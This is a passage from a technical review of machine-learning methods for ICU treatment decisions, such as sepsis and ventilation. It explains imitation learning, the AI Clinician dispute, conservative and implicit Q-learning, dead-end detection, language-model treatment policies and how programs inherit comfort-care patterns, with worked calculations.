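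Much of the program's success probably comes from the fact that patients usually stayed on or off antibiotics from one step to the next. After the first step, the learned rules fell into two groups. In one, 99.8% of the rules belonged to patients who had received antibiotics at the previous step, and in the other, 99.3% belonged to patients who had not.

### Ignoring what differs between hospitals

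A program that copies clinicians can also rely on the wrong clues. If patients with an unrelated condition happen to receive ventilators more often in one hospital, the program may use that condition to predict ventilation and then fail at other hospitals. Bica and colleagues designed invariant causal imitation learning to avoid this by comparing data from several environments, such as hospitals.

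The method splits each observation into a shared part, which the doctor's decision is supposed to depend on, and a part specific to the environment. A classifier predicts from the shared part which environment a patient came from, and training changes the shared part until the classifier's prediction is as uncertain as possible. Other terms in the loss make the two parts statistically independent and ensure that together they can predict the next observation. The policy takes only the shared part as input. An energy model like the one described above penalises choices whose predicted next state would be unfamiliar.

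The experiment used three environments of 2,000 MIMIC-III patients each, two for training and one for testing. MIMIC-III covers only one hospital, so the team created differences between the environments by adding artificial variables. These matched the clinician's ventilator decision with a probability of 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. If such a variable takes the opposite value whenever it doesn't match, a program that used only that variable could learn in training to do the reverse of what it indicates, and would then be wrong in 80% of the test cases.

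The new method chose the recorded action 85.5% of the time in the test environment, compared with 78.3% for cloning and 78.6% for energy-based distribution matching. It can therefore discard a false clue of a known kind, but the differences between real hospitals are harder to handle. The method assumes that doctors everywhere follow the same rule and that the data contain everything they act on. It would treat a habit shared by all the hospitals as part of that rule, and Bica and colleagues warn of harm if the expert's policy is flawed.

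### Children on heart-lung support

A program needs to know what clinicians did in order to copy them, but records don't always include this. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues, 2026) examines 78 children's courses of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) from a hospital in Dallas, lasting 215 hours on average. ECMO pumps a patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide when the heart or lungs are failing. The raw data did not record when staff intervened, so the team inferred actions from changes in hourly averages.

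| Quantity | Change that counts as an action |
|---|---|
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | more than 25 mmHg |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood | more than 5 mmHg |
| Oxygen saturation | more than 5 percentage points |
| Oxygen fraction in the gas supplied | more than 10 percentage points |

A larger rise counts as "increase", a larger fall as "decrease", and anything else as "same". Of these four quantities, staff set only the last. The other three are measurements of the child, which staff influence but which also change with the illness. If a child's lungs suddenly worsen and the oxygen pressure drops by 30 mmHg, the label is "decrease", as though someone had decided to lower it. The label is "same" if staff respond quickly enough to keep the pressure steady.

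Hourly averages can also hide changes to the machine's settings. Suppose a nurse raises the oxygen fraction from 40% to 55% at 10:30. The averages for the hours starting at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00 are 40%, 47.5% and 55%, so the increase appears as two changes of 7.5 points. Both are below the threshold, so both are labeled "same".

Three labels for each of four quantities give 81 combinations, so the team predicted each quantity separately. For each quantity, one model predicted whether it would change and another predicted the direction. The team compared a standard neural network, the decision-tree method XGBoost, and TabPFN, a neural network already trained on many artificial tables. In each round of testing, they held out one child and trained on the rest.

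TabPFN had the highest accuracy for most of the quantities, and its stated probabilities were closest to how often it was right. A model already trained on other tables is a sensible choice with so few patients. But the labels mix decisions with changes in the child's condition, so better predictions may partly be better forecasts of how the illness will develop. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues present TabPFN as a strong baseline for predicting clinicians' behaviour, which seems right for the one quantity that is actually a machine setting but too generous for the other three.

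Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the three labels, was a good choice of score. Most labels are "same", so a program that always predicted "same" would have high ordinary accuracy. Its balanced accuracy would be only one third, because it would get every "increase" and "decrease" wrong.

### Why repeating the last treatment scores so well

Most of the results above use action matching, which counts how often the program picks the clinician's recorded action. Treatment usually continues from one step to the next, so a program can score well by repeating the last action. The invented patient described earlier spends days 3 to 8 of a ten-day stay on a ventilator. With one-day steps, there are nine actions to predict after the first, and repeating the previous action gets seven of them right, or 78%. With one-hour steps, there are 239 predictions and still only two changes,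 so the score rises to 237/239, or 99.2%. In both cases the program misses the two important decisions, when to intubate her and when to extubate her.

This makes the ventilator results harder to interpret. Jarrett and colleagues compared their method with random choice and other learning methods, but not with repeating the last action. Bica and colleagues, who used one-hour steps, also left out that comparison. Repetition would score as low as their 85.5% only if patients went on or off the ventilator in 14.5% of hours, or about once every seven hours. Doctors do not intubate and extubate people that often, so repeating the last action would almost certainly have beaten every method they tested. The programs may not have had the last action as an input, but any doctor can see whether a patient is on a ventilator.

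Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) published a comparison close to this baseline in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* They trained models to predict treatment from different inputs, using data from 20,932 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III and 7,977 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, in MIMIC-IV. Both tasks had 25 actions. The table gives AUROC, and its first three rows show the range across three types of model.

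| Input | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|
| Current measurements only | 0.78–0.84 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Previous action only | 0.88–0.91 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Both | 0.91–0.95 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Full history, neural network | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The previous action alone predicted the next one better than all the current measurements together. It also did better than a recurrent decision tree of the POETREE type, which had the full history but scored 0.77 for sepsis. These results are averages, though, and the previous action was a much weaker predictor early in the stay and in patients whose condition was changing quickly, which is when a doctor would most want advice.

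Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, tested pure repetition on clinical assessments instead of treatments. Physicians in a surgical ICU in Mannheim answered a daily questionnaire about infection and organ failure on a tablet that displayed their previous answers. Copying yesterday's answers was 96.2% accurate, although it missed every change by definition. A neural network that also used the patient's measurements got 20.7% of the changed answers right but was only 93.4% accurate overall. If *r* is the share of answers that change, the difference in accuracy from copying is

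*r* × (share of changes predicted correctly) − (1 − *r*) × (share of stable answers wrongly changed)

With *r* = 3.81%, the network gained 0.0381 × 20.7 = 0.8 percentage points on the answers that changed. It wrongly altered 3.73% of the stable answers and so lost 0.9619 × 3.73 = 3.6 points. The method that detected no changes was therefore more accurate overall. After fine-tuning on these data, the small version of Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained forecasting model, differed from yesterday's answers in only 2 of 281,952 cases.

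Doctors may change treatments more readily than answers already on the screen, so 96.2% is not an estimate for drugs or ventilators. The formula still applies to treatments. A study that uses action matching should report the score for repeating the last action and count correct and false changes separately.

Studies of policies meant to improve on clinicians' decisions also report how closely those policies agree with clinicians. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) gives three measures of agreement for a sepsis policy trained on MIMIC-III, including the probability that the policy would take the clinician's action. It interprets a low probability as a sign that the action was poor according to the policy. But a badly trained policy would also produce low probabilities, so agreement alone cannot show whether the clinician's action or the policy was at fault.

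### Describing decisions and recommending them

A program meant to describe how clinicians decide should copy them faithfully, including their bad habits. It should give the probability of each choice, because giving only the most common one would hide disagreement between doctors. Researchers also need these probabilities to estimate from old records how another policy would have performed. For both uses, the previous treatment is a legitimate input because doctors take it into account.

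A program that perfectly copied one doctor would only tell that doctor what they were about to do, but one that copied many doctors might help by passing on common practice to someone inexperienced or reducing arbitrary differences between colleagues. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. They use one decision tree to predict whether treatment will change and a second to predict what it will change to, so that the many steps where treatment stays the same do not dominate the rules. They then recommend the most common choice for each kind of patient.

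A program that always recommends clinicians' most common choice can misrepresent how they treat patients over time. Suppose a patient's condition stays the same and clinicians have a 10% chance of changing the treatment at each step. The most common choice is always to continue, so the program never recommends a change, and it agrees with clinicians 90% of the time. Yet after ten steps, clinicians would have changed the treatment of about 65% of such patients (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A program that chose at random with the clinicians' probabilities would reproduce the 65%, but few doctors would accept advice that depended on chance.

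As a compromise, Matsson, Rao and colleagues suggest keeping only the *k* most common treatments and leaving the choice among them to the doctor. If three treatments have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, keeping the top two raises their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. This removes rare choices, some of which will be mistakes and some the right response to an unusual patient. In another version, the program picks whichever of the common treatments had the best average outcome among similar patients. This version no longer simply copies doctors, so confounding can again bias its choices.

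## How does a program try to do better than the clinicians it learned from?

To improve on clinicians, a program has to work out which of a dozen or more decisions contributed to a patient's single outcome. Komorowski and colleagues published the founding attempt in intensive care, the AI Clinician, in October 2018, and much of the later work responds to its weaknesses.

### Building the AI Clinician

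The team selected 17,083 admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III and summarised each patient every four hours with 48 variables, such as blood pressure, lactate and age. They built the program on 80% of the admissions and kept the other 20% for choosing between versions. A clustering algorithm sorted the summaries into 750 groups by similarity, and each group became a state. The actions were the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels described earlier. Each trajectory ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

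The team then estimated how patients respond to treatment by counting what happened after each action. If clinicians chose a certain action 100 times in one state, and 30 of those times the patient was in a certain other state four hours later, the estimated probability of that change is 0.3. The full table of these probabilities is a crude simulator of septic patients.

The clusters depend partly on chance, so the team repeated the procedure 500 times and kept the candidate that did best on the reserved 20%. Selecting it this way affects how far its score can be trusted. They then tested the candidate on 79,073 admissions to 128 units across the United States, taken from eRI, the larger Philips collection from which the public eICU database was drawn. eRI does not record survival at 90 days, so the team used death in hospital instead.

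### Working back from the outcome

The value of a treatment depends on the state it leads to, and the value of that state depends on the best treatment available there. The Bellman equation expresses this:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_s′ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [ *R*(*s*′) + *γ* max_b *Q*(*s*′, *b*) ]

Here *s*′ is the next state and *b* is any action available in it. The sum weights each possible next state by its probability. The AI Clinician uses *γ* = 0.99.

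Take the invented patient at step 1, with a pressure of 58 mmHg. Suppose that only three things can happen in the next four hours, and that the program currently puts the following values on them:

| Next state | Current value | Probability after norepinephrine | Probability after fluid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure stable | 70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Shock worse | −10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Death | −100 (reward) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

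The update for norepinephrine is

0.80 × 0.99 × 70 + 0.15 × 0.99 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−100) ≈ 49

and the same sum for fluid alone gives about 37. The program therefore prefers norepinephrine and values the patient's state at 49. In the next round, every state that can lead to this one uses the new figure. Repeated often enough, the updates carry the outcome at the end of the stay back to the first decisions.

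The AI Clinician uses policy iteration to look for a better policy than the clinicians'. It starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state under that policy, changes the policy to choose the highest-valued action in each state, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. To value the clinicians' own policy, the team used a related update that uses the action the doctor actually took next instead of the highest-valued one.

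### What it recommended

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. The eRI patients received a vasopressor 17% of the time, while the program would have given one 30% of the time, mostly at low doses. When clinicians' vasopressor doses differed from the program's recommendations, they were lower than recommended 75% of the time.

The estimated value on eRI was 84.5 for the program and 56.9 for the clinicians. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* describes the program's choices as "on average reliably higher" in value than those of human clinicians.

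This claim is easier to judge if the values are roughly converted into survival rates. Over 14 steps, about the average length of a trajectory, discounting reduces a survivor's +100 to about 88. A value of 56.9 then corresponds to about 82% of patients surviving, close to the 83.6% who actually left hospital alive, and a value of 84.5 corresponds to about 98%. If that were right, the program would have cut hospital deaths from 16% to about 2% by adjusting two treatments that do not act on the infection itself. This is not believable, and it suggests that something in the learning or the estimate is biased in the program's favour.

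### Disputes over its advice

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the program early and sharply in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built their own version from the published description, using one-hour steps and 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. One of these patients had a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for much of a fifteen-hour stretch, and the program recommended no treatment.

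The developers replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected that one patient, treated by a different model trained on a different group, shows nothing about their own model. They also thought the patient was unusual, because the real clinicians had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with hardly any increase in vasopressor, probably for reasons outside the data. Both objections are fair, but a program used in a hospital would also have to recommend treatment for unusual patients, and it would have no more information about such reasons.

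A second criticism is that in most of the developers' own 500 models, a policy of never giving any fluid or vasopressor had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the estimate for this policy can use only patients who received neither treatment, and these are the healthiest. They denied that the same bias explains the AI Clinician's score, because a program that benefited from it would mostly recommend no treatment, and theirs recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. Their explanation is surely right, but it means that the method can rate a deadly policy above ordinary care. A less extreme form of the bias could still raise the AI Clinician's score, even though the program does not withhold treatment from everyone.

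The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues argued that a program rewarded only for survival never learns the link between blood pressure and vasopressors, and might give the drugs to patients whose pressure is normal. The developers answered that treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes worsened survival in trials, and that survival is what patients care about. They also intended more patients to receive a low dose of vasopressor early, instead of large volumes of fluid. Rewarding survival is defensible, but the worry about blood pressure remains, because a model trained on the right outcome can still misestimate the drug's effects.

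Ji and colleagues found evidence of such a wrong picture. They used the AI Clinician's published code, so their results bear on it more directly. They looked for states where the program's advice was rare and aggressive, and for patients whose predicted outcomes were far better than their actual ones, then compared simulated stays with the medical notes. In one simulated stay, the heart surgery patient described earlier received a large dose of vasopressor, 0.675 micrograms per kilogram per minute, between hours 32 and 36, but her simulated blood pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44. In a real patient, the drug's effect is apparent within half an hour.

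The simulated stays were also too short. For the man with the lung tumour, two of the five ended after four hours and a third after twelve. Ji and colleagues traced this to the code, which cuts off the trajectory of any patient still in intensive care after 20 steps and attaches the 90-day outcome as though the patient had just left. The model is given the patient's state but not the step number, so it spreads these false departures over the whole stay and predicts that even very sick patients will leave early.

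In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, the developers presented simulations as evidence that the model fits the data. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the real data, and an average trajectory of 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. Ji and colleagues point out that comparing averages hides a mismatch in the distribution of trajectory lengths. Real trajectories were most often of intermediate length, whereas simulated ones were most often short, with longer ones steadily rarer.

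The dispute over whether the program recommends treatments that clinicians rarely chose is partly about emphasis. The developers wrote that it does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never took, and reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. In an average state, 5% is only about 13 of 260 training steps.

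Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely taken the action the program recommended. These states account for 26% of all recorded steps. In 99 of them, clinicians' most common choice included no vasopressor. The program recommended a vasopressor in 87 of these states, and in 49 the dose was in the upper half of recorded doses. The high doses therefore came largely from states where the program had the least evidence for them.

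The AI Clinician's developers called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment, and asked for prospective trials. Critics objected to the claim that its policy had a higher value than the clinicians' as much as to the program itself, and on that claim they had the stronger argument.

### Penalising hazardous decisions

Some of the developers later studied safety. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four decisions that experts would consider dangerous and counted them in 984,269 recorded time points from MIMIC-III. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates whether the patient has too little or too much fluid.

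| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Time points with this condition | Clinicians took the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Arterial pressure 55 or lower, venous pressure 5 or lower | no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
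| Arterial pressure 75 or higher, venous pressure 15 or higher, more than 10 litres of fluid retained | more than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Clinicians made one of these decisions 21,489 times. The rows add up to exactly 1,000 more than this total, because of overlap or a misprint. The original AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times. It did better than clinicians in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant.

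The team then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for every recorded decision that fitted one of the definitions. The number fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' figure. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because this avoids leaving low blood pressure untreated.

The penalty discourages hazardous decisions but does not forbid them, so the retrained program still recommended them nearly 19,000 times. One likely reason is that each state covers many patients and the program gives them all the same advice, including the few whose pressure is below 55. A rule that blocks the listed decisions would have reduced the number to zero and would be easier to explain to a doctor, but it would not specify what to recommend instead.

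The clinicians' figures also need careful interpretation. Intensive care staff are unlikely to have carelessly ignored very low blood pressure more than half the time. Festor and colleagues found that these patients were less ill in other respects, so doctors may have chosen to wait, and they acknowledge that some patients at the end of life remained in the data. A lower count means that the program follows four sensible rules more often, but the study did not examine whether patients would do better.

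The estimated values in the same study again look too good, at 99.5 for the original program and 90 for the retrained one, compared with 0 for clinicians. If survival still earned +100 and death −100, a value of 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died, but only about one in five did.

### Why rare treatments look too good

Part of the explanation is that the Bellman equation uses the highest value among the available actions. When the values are estimates, the highest one is often highest by chance.

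The heart surgery patient's case, with six survivors out of six, shows how little it takes. Suppose that a state has one common treatment with a true survival rate of 90%, and ten rare ones that are all worse, with a true rate of 80% and six recorded patients each. The chance that all six patients on a given rare treatment survive is 0.8⁶, or 26%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is

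1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

The program would therefore almost always find a rare treatment with a perfect record and choose it over the common one, even though every rare treatment is worse. The AI Clinician's requirement of at least five cases does not prevent this.

When the program overestimates a state's value, the Bellman update passes the excess back to every state that leads to it, and the program starts to favour treatments that take patients there. Neural networks make this worse because they produce a Q-value for every action, including treatments that no similar patient received. Because the program learns from fixed records, it never tries the overrated treatment, so nothing corrects the estimate.

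Confounding is a separate problem that can make a treatment look better or worse than it is, no matter how many cases there are. The methods described next do not correct for it.

### Staying near the recorded choices

Kumar and colleagues proposed conservative Q-learning in 2020. It adds a term to the training loss that lowers the Q-values of actions clinicians rarely chose. For a recorded action *a* in state *s*, followed by reward *r* and state *s*′, the loss is

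*L* = *α* [ log Σ_b e^*Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ] + ½ [ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − (*r* + *γ* max_b *Q*(*s*′, *b*)) ]²

The first part lowers all the Q-values in the state, the highest ones most, and raises the Q-value of the recorded action. The number *α* sets the strength of this effect. The second part makes the Q-values fit the Bellman equation.

If the program could set each Q-value separately, training would settle where

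*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ordinary estimate − *α* [ *π*(*a* | *s*) / *π*_c(*a* | *s*) − 1 ]

Here *π* is the probability the program would assign to the action if it turned its Q-values into probabilities, and *π*_c is the probability that clinicians chose it. An action loses value if the program favours it more than clinicians did.

For the heart surgery patient, we can compare just two actions, the common one, with 161 cases, and the rare one that the program recommended, with 6. With rewards scaled to +1 and −1, their ordinary estimates are 0.84 and 1.00. Clinicians chose the rare action in 3.6% of these 167 cases. If the program gives the two actions about equal probability and *α* is 0.02, the rare action's estimate falls by 0.02 × (0.5/0.036 − 1), or about 0.26, to 0.74. The common action's estimate rises by 0.01 to 0.85, so the program now recommends the common action.

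Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the problem in another way. It never asks for the value of an action that is not in the records. Instead of taking the maximum over all possible actions in the next state, it estimates a value *V*(*s*) from the recorded ones, using a lopsided squared error:

*L*_τ(*z*) = |*τ* − 1(*z* < 0)| *z*²

where *z* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), and 1(*z* < 0) equals 1 if *z* is negative and 0 otherwise. With *τ* = 0.5, *V* is the ordinary average. With *τ* = 0.8, the error counts four times as much when *V* is below a recorded action's value as when it is above, so *V* moves towards the better actions. If a state has three equally common actions worth 40, 60 and 80, the average is 60, the maximum is 80, and *τ* = 0.8 gives 70. The Q-values then come from the usual update, with *V*(*s*′) in place of the maximum.

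The method usually obtains a policy through weighted behavioural cloning, in which actions with above-average values count for more. A common weight is e^(*β*(*Q* − *V*)). For the two actions above, *V* is 0.86 when *τ* = 0.8. With *β* = 3, the rare action's probability rises from 3.6% to only about 5.7%, so six lucky patients no longer determine the advice.

Both methods still rely on imitating clinicians. The last step of implicit Q-learning is a weighted form of behavioural cloning. In conservative Q-learning, the added term is the cloning loss from the previous section, with Q-values in place of scores. When *α* is zero, the program relies entirely on its estimates, and when *α* is very large, it copies clinicians. DeepVent, the ventilator program described earlier, uses conservative Q-learning and lies between these extremes.

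Safer methods therefore imitate clinicians more closely. A cautious program can improve on clinicians only where they disagreed and enough of them chose the better treatment. Suppose that nearly every doctor in the database starts norepinephrine two hours too late. Starting earlier would be rare in the records, and the method would penalize it for being rare, just as it penalizes a dangerous dose. A researcher cannot distinguish the two from the records, so reducing *α* to allow earlier norepinephrine also allows the dangerous dose.

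### Learning what to avoid

Identifying treatments to avoid is a more modest aim than finding the best one, and it suits such records better. Fatemi and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. A medical dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

In their approach, a death earns −1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting. The Q-value then lies between −1 and 0. Without its minus sign, it estimates the probability that the patient dies after a treatment even if all later decisions are the best possible. A secure policy limits how often it chooses the treatment:

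*π*(*a* | *s*) ≤ 1 + *Q*(*s*, *a*)

If a treatment's Q-value is −0.9, the policy may choose that treatment at most 10% of the time. A second network, trained on recoveries instead of deaths, checks the first. In records of patients with sepsis, the method found states that looked like dead-ends. It also found differences between the treatments it rated as secure and those that clinicians gave.

A warning needs less evidence than a recommendation, and it leaves the choice among the remaining treatments to the doctor. But confounding is especially harmful here. Doctors give very high doses of vasopressor mainly to patients who are already dying, so the dose can look like the cause of the dead-end. A warning against it could then deprive a patient of the last treatment that might help.

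### Language models that describe the patient

In 2026, several teams added large language models (programs trained on a great deal of text) to this kind of learning. One design, *ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses the language model only to encode the patient's condition. It uses fixed templates to turn 45 measurements into three short descriptions, which cover the patient's overall condition, the response to the last treatment and the current risks. A small language model, which the team does not train further, then converts each description into 896 numbers.

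A separate model, a Decision Transformer, chooses among the 25 actions. It predicts the next action from the patient's history, the three descriptions and a target for the total reward still to come. The reward is a fall in SAPS-II, a score of how ill a patient is, rather than survival.

Training has two stages. In the first, the Decision Transformer learns to copy clinicians, and a forecasting model learns to predict the next state and the change in SAPS-II. In the second, the forecasting model is used to compare each recorded treatment with alternatives up to two levels away in fluid and vasopressor. Alternatives whose predicted outcomes are too uncertain are discarded, and the one with the lowest predicted SAPS-II is selected from the rest. If it is predicted to do better than the recorded treatment, the policy learns to choose it. Each treatment has only five levels, so for a patient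 on the middle level of both, the two-level limit allows all 25 actions.

The team tested each method by having it choose treatments for simulated patients over ten steps. ClinSDT's predicted SAPS-II improvement on MIMIC-III was 8.75 points, compared with 2.94 for the best alternative. On MIMIC-IV, the figures were 0.45 and 0.10. But each method's own forecaster both simulated the patients and scored the result, so a method could win because its forecaster overestimated improvement the most. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not on a common scale.

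The scores also vary erratically with which descriptions the system uses. On MIMIC-III, the score was 1.53 with no descriptions, 0.84 with two of the three, and 7.31 with only the description of the last response. If the descriptions only added useful information, two should not be worse than none. The Decision Transformer's reward target also came from the real patient's completed stay, information nobody would have at the bedside.

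### Language models that propose treatments

The other design uses a language model to propose treatments and a value estimate to select among them. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, call their version R-LLMC. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model to copy clinicians' decisions in MIMIC-III. Its input is a list of named measurements, such as a heart rate of 74 marked as normal, and its output is two digits from 0 to 4, one for vasopressor and one for fluid. Because only these digits are allowed, the team can calculate the exact probability of each of the 25 actions.

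A separate numerical model, trained in the manner of implicit Q-learning with *τ* = 0.8, estimates the value of each action. It makes two estimates and uses the lower one. At each step, the system draws eight proposals from the language model, sets aside those on which the two estimates differ too much, and recommends the remaining proposal with the highest estimated value. If the estimates differ too much on all eight, it chooses from the full set.

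Choosing the best of eight proposals moves the advice far from clinicians' practice, even though the language model's training is supposed to keep it close. Suppose the language model gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the value estimate ranks them in the opposite order. The system recommends the third action whenever it appears among the eight proposals, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. It recommends the most common action only if all eight proposals are that action, which happens with probability 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. The number of proposals therefore controls how closely the system imitates clinicians, as *α* does in conservative Q-learning, except that increasing the number of proposals reduces imitation.

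The team trained the system on 4,043 patients and tested it on 500 others. On a scale where survival counts as +1 and death as −1, the main estimate was 0.881 for R-LLMC and 0.667 for clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). The narrow interval is no reason for confidence, because so few patients' recorded care resembled the program's advice that the estimate carried only as much information as 1.9 patients. In 571 patients from a hospital in Beijing, the difference was 0.058, with an interval that included zero.

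Pei and colleagues also tested whether the language model was responsible for the gain. They replaced it with a small neural network that had learned to copy clinicians from the same measurements, given as plain numbers. The table shows the results of fitted Q-evaluation, the method that had overestimated returns in the diabetes simulator. The clinicians' figure was 0.567.

| How the system chooses | Language model proposes | Small network proposes |
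|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Best of eight, setting aside disputed values | 0.685 | 0.711 |
| Best of eight, keeping all proposals | 0.678 | 0.769 |

The selection step accounts for the gain, and the small network did at least as well as the language model. The language model's general medical knowledge was not enough on its own. Before learning from clinicians' decisions, the model scored 0.308, below the 0.395 for choosing actions at random, though a larger version with 14 billion parameters reached 0.512. These comparisons are more convincing than the claim that the program beats clinicians, because they use the same patients and the same method, but they still depend on estimates from old records.

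The language model puts the system's output in a form that doctors can read. A second copy of the model writes a short justification after the system has chosen the treatment, so a persuasive text cannot change the choice. In the team's sample display, the system continues a high volume of fluid although the patient's blood pressure is stable and her lactate is normal, and an imagined reviewer lowers the fluid from level 4 to level 1. The justification helps the reviewer notice the mismatch, but it cannot explain why the system chose that much fluid, because the model that writes it never receives the value estimates.

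## Which clinical errors does a copying program inherit?

Behavioural cloning treats every recorded choice as correct, and the safer forms of offline reinforcement learning also stay close to what clinicians did. But a recorded choice can be a bad example. The clinician may have been trying to keep a dying patient comfortable rather than alive, may have known something that the database lacks, may have followed a practice that doctors have since given up, or may have made a mistake. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

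### Treatment withdrawn from dying patients

In comfort care, doctors stop trying to prolong a patient's life and treat only pain and distress. Staff then reduce or stop the vasopressor while the patient's blood pressure falls and lactate rises. In the database, this looks like a decision to give less of the drug to someone who is getting worse.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) calls this pattern the "palliative confounder". It cites a review in which the share of ICU deaths that followed withdrawal of treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. The paper uses the term "toxic mimicry" when a program copies the pattern as if it were good treatment.

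Researchers looked for inherited errors in two models trained on records of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Both models receive 44 measurements at each of six four-hour steps and choose doses of fluid and vasopressor. The first, MedDT, is a Decision Transformer trained only to reproduce clinicians' doses. It also receives the previous doses and the total reward still to come. The second, HCT-RL, does not receive the previous doses and learns partly from estimates of each treatment's value, using conservative Q-learning.

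MedDT imitated clinicians much more closely than HCT-RL, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. Its estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation was also slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. A researcher who relied on these two scores would have chosen MedDT.

Ren and Liao then ran three audits in which they altered the patients' measurements and checked whether the recommended doses changed in a sensible direction.

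| Change to the measurements | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to creatinine, a measure of kidney function | doses shifted by 0.060 on average | doses shifted by 0.032 |
| Lactate set to each of 15 rising levels | treatment fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | treatment rose steadily, by about 10% |
| Blood pressure lowered, either alone or with rising heart rate and lactate | vasopressor rose about equally in both cases | vasopressor rose faster when all three worsened |

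In the lactate audit, HCT-RL recommended more treatment with every increase in lactate (rank correlation +1.00), while MedDT tended to recommend less as lactate rose (−0.67). Ren and Liao conclude that MedDT had learned this pattern from dying patients. They also ran the first and third audits on MIMIC-IV without retraining the models. On that dataset, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when blood pressure, heart rate and lactate all worsened than when only blood pressure fell.

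At the bedside, such a model would undertreat the patients in the deepest shock, and perhaps some groups more than others, since end-of-life decisions vary between groups. But the audits do not establish that comfort care is the cause. The two models differ in their inputs, their training goal and the weight they give to different records, so nobody can tell which difference produced the result. HCT-RL's imitation loss might explain much of it, because an error counts 21 times as much at steps where clinicians gave a meaningful dose as at steps where they gave almost nothing. Steps at which staff had stopped the drugs therefore have very little influence on training.

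The altered patients are also artificial. The lactate audit raises lactate to as much as five standard deviations above the average and holds it there for all six steps, leaving everything else as recorded. MedDT's input is therefore a record with extreme lactate but only modest doses. In real records, that combination may well come from patients whose doctors had decided against intensive treatment. A low dose would then be an accurate prediction of what clinicians did, but very bad advice for a patient who wants to live.

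It is also unclear whether fluid or vasopressor doses fell, because the lactate audit combines the two into one number. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests using repeated lactate measurements to guide resuscitation, but advises adjusting fluid to the individual after the first dose instead of continuing until lactate is normal. Giving less fluid when lactate is high is therefore not always wrong. The third audit measures vasopressor alone, so it is better evidence about that drug. Both audits used only one of five training runs, and Ren and Liao acknowledge results may vary between runs.

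The creatinine audit is the least convincing. Creatinine is relevant because failing kidneys affect how much fluid a patient can tolerate. The audit would also give a perfect score to a program that chose the same dose for every patient.

### Finding comfort care in the records

A more direct test would be to remove comfort-care patients from the training data and check whether MedDT still reduces treatment as lactate rises. MIMIC-III has some labels for the goal of care, although Ren and Liao write that the records have none. Staff chart each patient's code status, which specifies whether to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops, and one possible entry is "comfort measures only". reprodICU's *Code Status* lists where these entries and their times appear in MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU. A database script for MIMIC-III, *R/m3_addMatView.R*, extracts the time of each patient's first comfort-measures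 entry.

*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) used these labels to repeat its analysis without patients on comfort measures only, which removed 973 patients from its MIMIC-III cohort and 2,593 from its eICU cohort.

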